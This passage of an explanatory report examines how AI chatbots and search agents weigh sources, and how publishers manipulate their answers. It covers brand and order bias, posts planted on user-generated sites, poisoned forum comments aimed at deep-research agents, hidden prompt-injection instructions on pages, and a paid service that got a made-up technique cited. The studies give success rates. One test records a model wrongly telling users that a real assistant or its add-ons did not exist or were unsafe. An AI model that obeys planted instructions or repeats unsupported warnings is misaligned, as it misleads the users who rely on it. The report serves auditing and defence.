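In the earlier rotation test, Chen and Koudas measured whether the answer cited each source at all. They used 100 real questions with eight retrieved sources each and placed every source in every position. The model behind their ChatGPT data cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last, a difference of 17.6 points (95% interval 15.1 to 20.3). The Gemini model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers, whatever its position. Neither of these small models searched the web during the experiment.

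A search usually puts the most relevant pages first, so a model that relies more on those pages isn't necessarily biased towards their position. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimated how much each document contributed to an answer. With the documents in ranked order, the first ones contributed most in all the tested models. After the documents were shuffled, the contributions were spread evenly across positions, which suggests that these models had relied on the documents' content rather than their order.

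The order of search results can also affect how a model interprets a disagreement between sources. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) had models classify conflicts, for example as a difference of opinion or the result of an outdated page. Shuffling the results changed the classification for 5.4% to 42.1% of queries across 11 specialised models, and for 9.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the effect of order varies between models, an auditor has to test the chatbot in question.

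### Brand names and prior knowledge

A brand name can bring the model's prior knowledge into the answer even when the pages contain all the relevant facts. Chen and Koudas described five products in profiles of about the same length, added an excerpt from an independent page on each, and asked the models for the best three. They did this with the brand names shown and with them hidden, keeping the facts the same. Repeating an identical prompt also changed the products' chances of a top-three place, but revealing the brands changed them 2.1 times as much in ChatGPT's model and 3.3 times as much in Gemini's.

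In ChatGPT's model, the internet provider Spectrum lost 33 points once its name appeared, while Google Fiber gained 12. These shifts may be justified, because a name can bring in true information that the profile left out. So Chen and Koudas also tested the models with the names rotated among the profiles, and told them that the names were random and meant nothing. The same profile still reached the top three in 80% of ChatGPT's answers under one name and 39% under another. In Gemini's model, the gap was 18 points.

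Publishers' names had much less influence here, at 1.3 and 1.6 times the ordinary variation. Khan and colleagues found strong preferences, but in their test the publisher's name was the only difference between two texts. Here, the name was attached to one short excerpt in a comparison of five products with different facts. A publisher's reputation may matter most when little else separates the sources.

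Prior knowledge also affects whether a page can change a model's answer. Metales and colleagues included false claims that contradicted well-known facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 31% of these after three differently worded reports, compared with 100% of the false claims about invented people. But it accepted only 41% of true reports that a known fact had changed. The resistance that protects users from false pages can therefore also lead a model to keep giving an outdated answer after the correct one is on the web.

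A label can overcome this resistance. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave models a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the eight models, the note reversed 45% to 88% of the trivia answers that had been correct without it. Models adopted the wrong answer more often when the label sounded more authoritative. Anyone can write "verified" on a web page, although a label inside a retrieved page may have less effect than a separate note in the prompt.

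### Whether models recognise a reliable source

These results may arise because models can't tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, or because they can but other features of the input decide their answers. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested separately whether models recognize the more reliable source and whether they side with it. In their scenarios, two sources disagree. One was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim the model supported. Then they swapped the two records and asked again.

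If the records are the only difference and one of the two claims must be true, the better source has a 7/8 probability of being right, because the other source, which is right half the time, is no better than a coin toss. A model that used the records should therefore switch to the other claim after every swap, which would be an effect of 100 points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of text order |
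|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 1 point |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 14 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 0 points | 8 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but two of them hardly used that knowledge. The order of the text had only a small effect on both, so it doesn't explain this. GPT-5.4 did respond to other features of the evidence. Its choice changed by 70 points depending on whether reports came from separate observations or the same one, the largest such effect among the 13 models tested. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar gap in medicine, where models gave too much weight to several publications from one clinical trial even though they could recognise the shared origin.

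The gap shrank in Qwen3.5 27B when Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts before the question, and the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to 26. When they organised those facts by source and added a rule for weighing them, the effect reached 64 points. So this model could use the records but didn't do so by default. In the smaller Qwen3.5 9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

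These scenarios are easier than the web in one respect, because web pages don't come with a count of how often their publisher was right. A chatbot has to infer reliability from the publisher's name and the text. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) found that models can judge the authority of web domains but did worse when they also saw the page's text. The benchmark measures authority by links from other websites, which is closer to measuring prominence than accuracy. Still, the result fits the older finding by Wan and colleagues, since the text is what a publisher can most easily adapt to the question.

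Asking a chatbot which sources it trusts gives an auditor only weak evidence of how it uses them. Schuster and colleagues compared what models chose when sources conflicted with what they answered when asked directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model showed a significant preference for one source but said the other was more credible.

Much of the evidence in this section comes from small or older models. Schuster and colleagues tested models with at most 72 billion parameters and didn't let them reason before answering. The only commercial models Khan and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano. Results for GPT-6 Sol suggest that some newer models weigh sources far better, but the improvement isn't uniform. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6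 Sol could use results from biological experiments to judge how likely a hypothesis was. Given one true and one false hypothesis, the models rated the true one higher about three quarters of the time. But their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

None of these experiments tested whether a leading chatbot that searches the live web will favor a weak source over a strong one when the weak source's claim is repeated. The closest result, from Zhang and colleagues, is encouraging. GPT-6 Sol's choice changed by 42 points when they replaced two reports of one observation with reports of two separate observations, so it did distinguish repeated evidence from independent evidence. But the scenarios stated where each report came from, and web pages that reword the same press release usually don't.

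## Measuring how easily a publisher can change an answer

In the previous section's experiments, researchers gave the model the conflicting pages directly. A manufacturer who wants chatbots to recommend the Cedar, the loudest of the three invented purifiers, must first get its text to the model through a search. It could publish an ordinary page, which requires only an account on a public website, or add a comment to a forum thread that chatbots already retrieve. If it controls a page's code, it could also hide instructions there that only software reads.

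An attempt to change an answer can succeed at one stage and fail at another, so an auditor should record exposure, citation and mention separately. Exposure means the search returned the altered text to the model. Citation means the answer links to the altered page, and mention means the answer repeats the planted name or claim. An answer may cite a forum thread for one comment and ignore the planted one, or mention a planted name without linking to the page it came from.

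### Publishing an ordinary page

The most complete test of ordinary publishing is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), by Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai. They measured which websites chatbots cite, whether an ordinary person can publish there, and whether new posts then reach the chatbots' answers. The paper is due to appear at NDSS 2027, a security conference.

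In March, the researchers put 120 questions, about half of them in Chinese, to ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI search and six Chinese services, including Doubao and DeepSeek. The answers contained 17,211 citations of 6,356 websites, and 36% of the citations came from Grok. Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, gave 70.8% of its citations to its 20 most-cited websites, while DeepSeek gave only 20.5% to its top 20. The top 20 sites also differed between chatbots, with an average similarity of 0.20 between any two lists. This is partly because of ownership, as Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to websites that belong to Baidu, 13.7 times the share that the other chatbots gave them.

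On average, 8.2 of a chatbot's ten most-cited websites let ordinary users publish, though not every cited page on those sites is user-generated. YouTube, for example, also hosts broadcasters. To test how open such sites are, the researchers chose 22, tried to open three accounts on each and published up to 20 harmless posts per account. They rated the barriers to opening an account as low or medium on 19 sites. On 18, posts appeared within minutes or without visible review. Fifteen sites had low or medium barriers to both steps. Among the stricter sites, Yahoo accepts only partner media, the Chinese news site Toutiao requires an established following, and Reddit requires a record of contributions that other users have approved.

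Liu and colleagues then published 27 articles, one per topic on each of nine sites. The three topics were an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers. Every article contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise in an answer. They checked beforehand that these markers did not appear in the chatbots' answers or in web search results. They then asked the chatbots five questions per topic every day for a week.

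Eight of the ten chatbots cited the invented concept within seven days. DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, did not. The other two topics did much worse:

| Topic | Chatbots that cited an article | Citation rate from the first citation on | Citation rate over the whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | about 37% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | about 9% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | about 5% |

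The third column leaves out chatbots that never cited the topic and, for the rest, all days before the first citation, so each chatbot's count begins with a citation. The last column divides the same citing answers by 350, the number of answers ten chatbots would give in a week if each were asked five questions a day. Its figures are slightly too low because about 4% of the answers are missing from the data. Across all three topics, Liu and colleagues report that 17.5% of the week's answers cited one of their articles and 7.5% contained a marker.

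To check whether the result depended on the concept they had chosen, they repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, such as a toy, a bookshop and a theme park. This time they published three posts per subject, on the sites that had worked best. Chatbots picked up every subject except a storage box, whose name they seem to have mistaken for something else. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. All ten subjects were data voids by design, much like the hot-dog ranking described earlier, so these rates apply to questions that no other page answers.

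#### Why the choice of website mattered

For each of five little-known travel destinations, Liu and colleagues published one article on a website that chatbots often cited and a matching article on one that chatbots rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site surfaced first every time. The researchers then kept adding posts to the other sites. The most successful of these sites needed 20 posts before any chatbot used one, and a self-hosted WordPress site was still uncited after 40.

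These numbers don't show how many pages in a bad location would have the same effect as one in a good location. The destinations, websites and claims all varied from pair to pair, and the researchers waited only a week for the WordPress posts to appear, while a search index may take longer to add an unfamiliar site. Using one's own site isn't always a handicap, since the BBC reporter published the hot-dog ranking on his. But the result is evidence against the common assumption that anyone who publishes enough pages will soon show up in the answers.

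More articles on a single well-placed site went along with more citations. Across the ten chatbots, the total rose from 24 citations for a subject with one article on the Chinese portal Sohu to 128 for a subject with 20, about five times as many citations for 20 times as many articles. Each number of articles was tested with a different invented subject, so differences between the subjects could explain some of the increase.

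A page can keep influencing a chatbot's answers after it is deleted. The researchers deleted all 27 articles on the eleventh day, but Doubao kept citing the invented concept for the remaining four days of the test. An auditor who finds a dead link under an answer therefore can't assume that the chatbot made up the link.

#### What $14 bought

Liu and colleagues also found 13 companies that advertise GEO services. In a single test, they made up a fake scientific imaging technique and paid a Chinese provider $14, its cheapest option, to promote it. Within 28 minutes, 13 posts had appeared on five websites. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details.

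This experiment covered one purchase, one invented subject and one chatbot, so it can't show how often such services succeed. It does establish each step from the payment to the chatbot's answer, which the providers' advertising can't. It also suggests that the test of the 22 websites understates where a paying client can get posts published. The provider used older accounts that had already posted on unrelated subjects, and placed four of the 13 posts on Toutiao, where the researchers' new accounts couldn't publish.

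### Adding to a page that chatbots already read

A comment on a popular forum thread benefits from the thread's existing search ranking, while a new page has to rank on its own. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines how such comments can influence deep-research agents, which break a question into many searches and write a long report with citations.

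Running many searches does not necessarily dilute the influence of a single page, because the searches often return the same pages. The researchers found this when they ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. People can ask how to cancel an internet contract in dozens of ways, but one long thread on the subject matches most of them, so a search engine keeps returning it. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. In at least ten of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one forum, video or wiki page for two or more questions. This fits the ChatGPT traces described earlier, in which a small core of pages kept coming back.

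User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages that the three systems retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. These shares are probably higher than they would be for questions in general, because Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people like to ask strangers for advice. For weight-loss supplements, none of the systems had more than one recurring user-generated page. Among commercial agents, Gemini Deep Research gave 12.1% of its reports' citations to user-generated content, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's agent.

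Political answers vary as much in how often they cite pages that anyone can publish, such as forum posts and personal blogs. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 280 questions about the positions of Japanese and American parties, five times each. Such pages received 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American parties but 7.2% of GPT-5's on Japanese ones. Gemini's share on Japanese parties was 19.9%, so the figure of about 30% that the paper's introduction presents as general does not hold for all the answers. The parties' own websites received 61% to 63% of the citations on Japanese parties and 27% to 44% on American ones. The answers also followed the wording of pages that anyone can publish less closely than that of official pages. The researchers planted no pages themselves,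 so their figures show how often chatbots cite pages that someone could use to influence an answer, but not whether anyone does so.

#### A test that left the live web alone

Zhang and colleagues planted text only in a simulation. They placed a program between the agent and its search engine. The program changed search results only when they included a chosen page, adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or service. The public could not come across the planted text.

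With one altered page per topic, the results were:

| System | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The abstract's claim that agents cited the planted content in 38% to 51% of the reports is misleading. That range comes from the third column, which counts mentions and excludes runs in which the search didn't return the altered page. The introduction describes the same figures correctly. Of all reports, 22% to 37% mentioned the invented name.

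The abstract's figure of 30% to 53% for altering an entire Reddit community contains a similar error. In the paper's results, this range comes from a test with three altered threads, and it again counts mentions only among reports with exposure. Of all reports in that test, 18% to 31% mentioned the name.

#### Multiplying exposure by mention

An invented name can't appear in a report unless the search returned the altered text, so

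Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention, given exposure)

Suppose that the search returns an altered thread in 60% of runs, and that 45% of the reports written from it mention the planted name. Then

0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27

Out of 100 reports, 60 draw on searches that returned the text, and 27 of those mention the name. A security company could truthfully report a rate of 45% (27 of 60), but a user's risk of reading the name is 27%. If moderators deleted half of such comments before the search engine recorded them, only 30 of 100 reports would draw on searches that returned the text. The user's risk would fall to 13.5%, while the company's figure would still be 45%.

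The two factors can differ widely between topics. Zhang and colleagues ran a further simulation with 460 questions about medical supplements, most of them without official approval. Exposure was only 21.5%, and 46.5% of the exposed reports mentioned the invented compound, so the overall rate was 10%. The agent was about as easily influenced as before, but it encountered the planted text far less often.

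With a real product, the calculation needs a baseline because the answer might have named the product anyway. Suppose that a chatbot already recommends the Cedar in 20% of answers, and that exposure to a planted comment raises this to 45%. With an exposure of 0.6, the share becomes

0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.35

The comment therefore adds 15 percentage points. Attributing all 35% to it would more than double its effect.

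#### How realistic the simulation was

Zhang and colleagues describe their test as conservative because they put the planted text at the end of the page's content. This is fair for whole threads, where the text came after about a thousand words of other people's comments and exposed agents still mentioned the name 30% to 53% of the time. But the figures in the table come from tests in which the agents read only the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. The planted text added 13 words to an extract of about 25, so it made up about a third of what the model saw of that page. A real search engine selects its own extract and might well leave out a new comment.

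The test also assumed that the comment stays online. Reddit, the source of most of the user-generated content, was one of the stricter sites in the Fudan test, where posts had a high risk of deletion. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long planted comments survive on Reddit, but they report that after a draft of their paper became public, several online communities said they had already received such manipulative posts and changed how they moderate.

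All three agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and the researchers couldn't intercept the commercial agents' searches. The later section on defences covers the countermeasures the researchers tried.

### Hiding instructions to the model in a page

Hidden instructions were the main worry in 2024, when researchers first showed that a seller's page could influence a chatbot's recommendations. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) used an algorithm to find text that, when added to a product's description, made open models such as Llama 2 more likely to recommend that product first. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested a commercial product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. An invented camera with hidden instructions on its page received 2.5 times as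 many recommendations as a comparable invented camera. When an invented camera competed with cameras from brands such as Nikon, hidden instructions raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%.

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) took the weakest of eight products in each of 50 categories and tried to promote it. Text they developed against GPT-4 Turbo also worked on an online model from Perplexity, where it moved products up by almost three places on average.

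These experiments measured how often an attempt succeeded once the model had the page, like the third column in the table above. They didn't measure exposure, because Kumar and Lakkaraju put the product descriptions straight into the model's input, Nestaas and colleagues told Bing to search their own website, and Pfrommer and colleagues gave Perplexity's model the addresses of the pages.

Models have since become much better at ignoring hidden commands. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, replacing up to three of the ten search results with manipulated pages. It measured how often the answer recommended the product or service these pages promoted.

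| Manipulated results | Average of the 13 models | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False facts hidden in the same way | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| One page that looks like an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another, one of them seemingly official | 37.2% | 75.0% |

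Visible claims changed the models' answers far more than hidden commands did. A model can learn not to follow commands in web pages, but it has to read the pages' claims and draw conclusions from them to answer a question. The study compared current models under one set-up and didn't rerun the 2024 attacks, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from different wording.

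People still put instructions aimed at AI models on web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found such instructions on thousands of live pages, and most of the instructions were variations on a small number of templates. An auditor who finds such text on a cited page has good evidence of what the publisher wanted, but should test whether removing it changes the answer before concluding that it had an effect.

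### Whether the results carry over to contested topics

In live tests, answers changed most often when nobody else had written about the subject. Most people ask about subjects covered by hundreds of pages, many of them good, and the evidence for those subjects is thinner and more mixed.

The debate about junior programmers in the Fudan study is the closest live test. Only about 5% of the week's answers cited one of the planted articles, and after the first citation only three answers repeated any of their made-up details. The articles about an invented keyboard, which had to compete with real ones, also had little effect. Chatbots cited them more often than the articles on the debate, but repeated their details in only four answers. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know why, since the topics differed in the type of question as well as in the competition.

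However, the American radio business programme Marketplace reported that a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products, even though deodorant is not an obscure subject. The report gives no success rate, so the case shows only that such a result is possible.

The simulation by Chen and colleagues can separate persuasion from search ranking. For each question, it kept at least seven of the ten real search results alongside the manipulated ones. Having good pages in the results wasn't enough to protect the weaker models. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted product in 39% of cases when one page supported it, 55% with two agreeing pages and 77% with three. Neither repeating the same page nor changing its position in the results made a difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted to copies and rewordings in much the same way, as described in the previous section.

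But the study assumed that the manipulated pages would reach the top ten, which is the hard part on a well-covered topic. If, hypothetically, three planted pages reached the top ten in 5% of searches, even the 77% rate would mean changing only 0.05 × 0.77, or about 4%, of answers. The rate at which pages change answers once they are in the top ten probably applies to contested topics better than the assumption that they get there.

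Adding to an existing page avoids much of this difficulty, because the page already ranks well in the search. Adding to a forum page is therefore the more plausible threat on topics where people look for other people's experience. Results still varied by subject in the deep-research simulation, where exposed agents mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30%. On topics where official sites fill the results, there may be no suitable page to alter.

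The choice of model matters at least as much as the topic. Across all the manipulations, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted product in 31.4% of cases, GPT-5.4 mini in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But a low rate on one kind of question doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. When Chen and colleagues asked which add-on to install in an AI assistant, and three planted pages praised an invented one, GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases. Claude rejected it in all 18. But in eight of ten tests with unaltered search results, Claude told users that OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, or its add-ons didn't exist or weren't safe. An audit that counts only successful manipulations would miss these errors.

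Counting only full recommendations also misses smaller effects. When the three pages that cite one another did not produce a recommendation, 15% of the answers still moved noticeably towards the promoted claim, as judged by GPT-5.4 mini.

### Running such a test without misleading anyone

Researchers disagree about whether to publish planted text. Zhang and colleagues consider it unethical to put manipulated content on the live web, and accept that they therefore can't test commercial agents end to end. Liu and colleagues did publish such content, but excluded health, finance, politics, public safety and anything aimed at vulnerable people. They deleted their posts within four weeks of each phase, then asked the chatbots again to see whether any trace remained.

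Their precautions had gaps. The article on junior programmers added an invented statistic to a real debate, and the travel articles made conflicting claims about real places, so someone who asked a chatbot about these subjects in those weeks could have received a false answer. The researchers also had no control over the 13 posts they had paid for, and could only ask the provider and the websites to delete them.

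An auditor can avoid most of these problems:

1. Invent the subject. Choose a harmless product or idea, with a name that no person or company uses, and check that chatbots and search engines don't already know it.
2. Simulate the search results wherever possible. Save the real results, add the test text to a private copy and give both versions to the model. The unaltered version supplies the baseline.
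3. Run both versions many times, and report exposure, citation and mention separately, each as a share of all runs.
4. Tell the companies before publishing. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten, and six replied that they would take them into account. Nestaas and colleagues informed the companies affected in March 2024 and waited 90 days before making their results public.
5. Publish the rates and the method of measurement, but keep back the planted texts. Chen and colleagues release theirs only on request, to people who agree not to use them on the live web.

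A simulation can't measure exposure for a new page, because someone has to publish the page before a search can find it. But the page can be truthful. The small testing site could publish a genuine purifier test that contains an unusual but accurate phrase, and measure how often chatbots retrieve the page. Multiplying that rate by the rate of mentions in a simulation gives only a rough estimate of what a dishonest page in the same place could achieve, because a search engine may rank the two texts differently.

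## Checking whether the cited pages support the answer and are independent

Suppose a chatbot says that the Alder, the invented purifier from earlier sections, has a noise level of 24 decibels, and cites five pages. One page may not mention noise at all, even if the figure is correct. Another may state the figure but be wrong. Or all five may have copied it from the manufacturer's specification sheet. An auditor therefore has to check separately whether each page supports the sentence, whether the page is right, and how many independent sources the five pages represent.

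### Going through an answer claim by claim

These checks need only the finished answer and its links:

1. Split the answer into single claims. "The Alder costs $89 and its filter lasts a year" contains two.
2. Open every page cited for each claim and save a copy, because pages change.
3. Mark how well the pages support the claim.
4. Trace the claim to its origin, meaning whoever made the measurement, saw the event or first published the figure.

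For the third step, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used five labels. The last column shows how often each label applied to the 98,020 claims it checked.

| Label | Meaning | Example from an AI Overview | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
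| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | *Good Grief* is from 2024 (one page gives 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it, without an orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

Researchers usually summarise such marks with two measures that Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of factual sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they stand behind. An invented answer shows how the two can differ:

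| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alder clears smoke from a bedroom in 14 minutes. | Testing site: the figure | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It makes 24 decibels of noise. | Testing site: the figure. Shop: nothing on noise | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It costs $89 and its filter lasts a year. | Shop: the price. Manual: the filter life | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
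| It is the best-selling budget purifier. | No citation | No | none |

Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/5, or 80%. In the third row, each page supports only half of the sentence, but both count because together they support all of it. An auditor needs both measures because a chatbot could raise its recall by attaching 20 links to every sentence, or its precision by citing sources only for the easiest claims.

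### How often the citations hold

Liu, Zhang and Liang tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023, asking each 1,450 questions and having 34 people judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, though people still quote them as if they described current chatbots.

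*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat. It asked about 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, each in six ways. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews for trending Google searches in March and April 2026, 37% of them on sports. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) collected AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions in September.

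| Study | What the researchers checked | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Each sentence against its own citations | 51.5% |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Each claim against the cited pages | 74% (Qwen Chat) to 86% (Perplexity) |
| Xu and colleagues | Each claim against every page the overview cited | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Each statement that had a citation against the pages cited for it | about 57% |

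The unit of measurement accounts for some of these differences. If 89% of claims have support, both claims in a two-claim sentence will have support only about 0.89 × 0.89 = 79% of the time. Xu and colleagues also compared each claim with every cited page, which makes finding support more likely than comparing it only with the page linked beside it.

The last two rows describe the same product within six months, yet they differ by more than 30 points. The questions were very different, since trending searches are a few words long, while half of the health questions had at least 31 words and many described a complicated case. Support also fell as the health questions became more complex. Health as a subject can't explain the gap, because it was the best category in Xu and colleagues' data, with 94.8% of claims supported, although that figure comes from only 74 overviews.

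The software that judged the answers also differed. On a sample of 100 statements, the program that Agnoli and colleagues used accepted 54% as supported, while human coders accepted 67%. The 57% estimate corrects for the program's strictness, but its 95% interval runs from 45% to 69%. The estimate also leaves out factual statements without a citation, which made up a fifth of all statements. If those counted as unsupported, as they do in citation recall, the share would fall to about 40%.

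The 11% failure rate that Xu and colleagues found is probably too high. They didn't read cited pages on social media and video platforms. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time they saved them, so correct forecasts looked unsupported.

In both studies, answers often included claims that the cited pages did not support. Xu and colleagues found that claims no cited page mentioned were 2.6 times as common as claims a cited page contradicted. In the health study, one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

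### Whether the cited pages are right

A supported answer isn't necessarily a correct one. Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was unrelated to the share of its statements that were supported. Overviews without citations scored 40%, and those with citations scored 39%. Where the physicians had named specific false or dangerous claims to avoid, 22% of the overviews contained at least one.

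The model may have answered largely from prior knowledge and attached pages afterwards, or the pages may have been outdated. The study can't separate these explanations, but in this sample a well-supported overview was no more likely to be medically correct than a poorly supported one.

To judge sources at scale, researchers usually rely on ratings of whole websites. Vykopal and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and classed 71% of GPT-5's rated sources and 86% of Perplexity's as credible. Across the assistants, only 0.7% to 2.3% of sources were unreliable. But GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. Qwen Chat rarely cited unreliable sources, but when it did, about 60% of the answer's factual claims relied on them.

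Whether AI Overviews cite better pages than ordinary Google results depends on how many of those results are compared. Xu and colleagues found that overviews cited more credible websites than the full first page of results, averaging 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they compared overviews with only the top five results, the advantage disappeared (0.734 against 0.740). Agnoli and colleagues also compared overviews with Google's top five and found the overviews' sources slightly worse. The first page as a whole scores lower mainly because of results further down, which include many social media posts. A reader who would have opened only the first few results therefore doesn't get more credible sources from the overview.

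A wrong source can cost shoppers money. Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned against the site in 24% of its answers that included one, so Perplexity and Gemini together did so in only about 3% of theirs.

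The "risky" category is broad and includes inactive domains. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that 367 of the 718 risky domains were inactive in the test, which Podqi ran in September with the analytics firm Gauge. Someone could register those addresses again for a scam, but they weren't necessarily dangerous at the time. Podqi also wrote the questions itself and sells protection against such sites, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary shoppers would be shown a risky site. It is still useful to know that questions about a brand's regional website or international delivery did worst, with a risky site in 16% of answers. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* reports that chatbots sometimes presented a regional store for a brand that had none in that country. It is safer to start from the brand's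 main website and follow its link to a regional shop.

### How much five pages are worth

Five citations look like stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on where the pages got their information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes the difference measurable:

odds after reading = odds before × likelihood ratio of each independent page

A page's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the page would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. If 60% of such pages would carry a true claim and 20% a false one, the ratio is 3. Suppose that a reader gives the claim a 10% chance at the start, which is odds of 1 to 9:

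| Pages | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 10% |
| One page | 3/9 | 25% |
| Five copies of one page | 3/9 | 25% |
| Two independent pages | 9/9 | 50% |
| Three independent pages | 27/9 | 75% |
| Five independent pages | 243/9 | 96% |

Someone who mistakes five copies of one source for five independent sources becomes almost certain of a claim that is probably false. Models make the same mistake. In the earlier experiments, they favored a social media claim over a government source once the claim appeared twice.

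Many real cases lie in between, because an editor who checks a story before reprinting it adds some evidence. If each of the four copies had a light check with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the odds would be 3 × 1.2⁴ / 9 = 0.69, a probability of 41%. A page can also provide almost no evidence by itself. A manufacturer would call its purifier quiet whether or not it was, so the likelihood ratio of that praise is close to 1, and ten advertisements leave the probability at about 10%. Two laboratories that used the same faulty instrument aren't independent either, even if neither copied the other.

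An auditor should therefore group pages by origin and count the groups. Signs of a shared origin include the same unusual figure, misprint or quotation, and publication within hours of one another. If four of the five pages on the Alder's noise lead back to the specification sheet and one to the testing site's own measurement, the answer has two origins, and the testing site is the only one without a product to sell.

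### The Pravda network

The pro-Russian Pravda network, which consists of about 150 websites, is a large-scale example of this problem. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its seemingly independent sites copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and do no reporting of their own. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the sources on the network's German site were Telegram channels.

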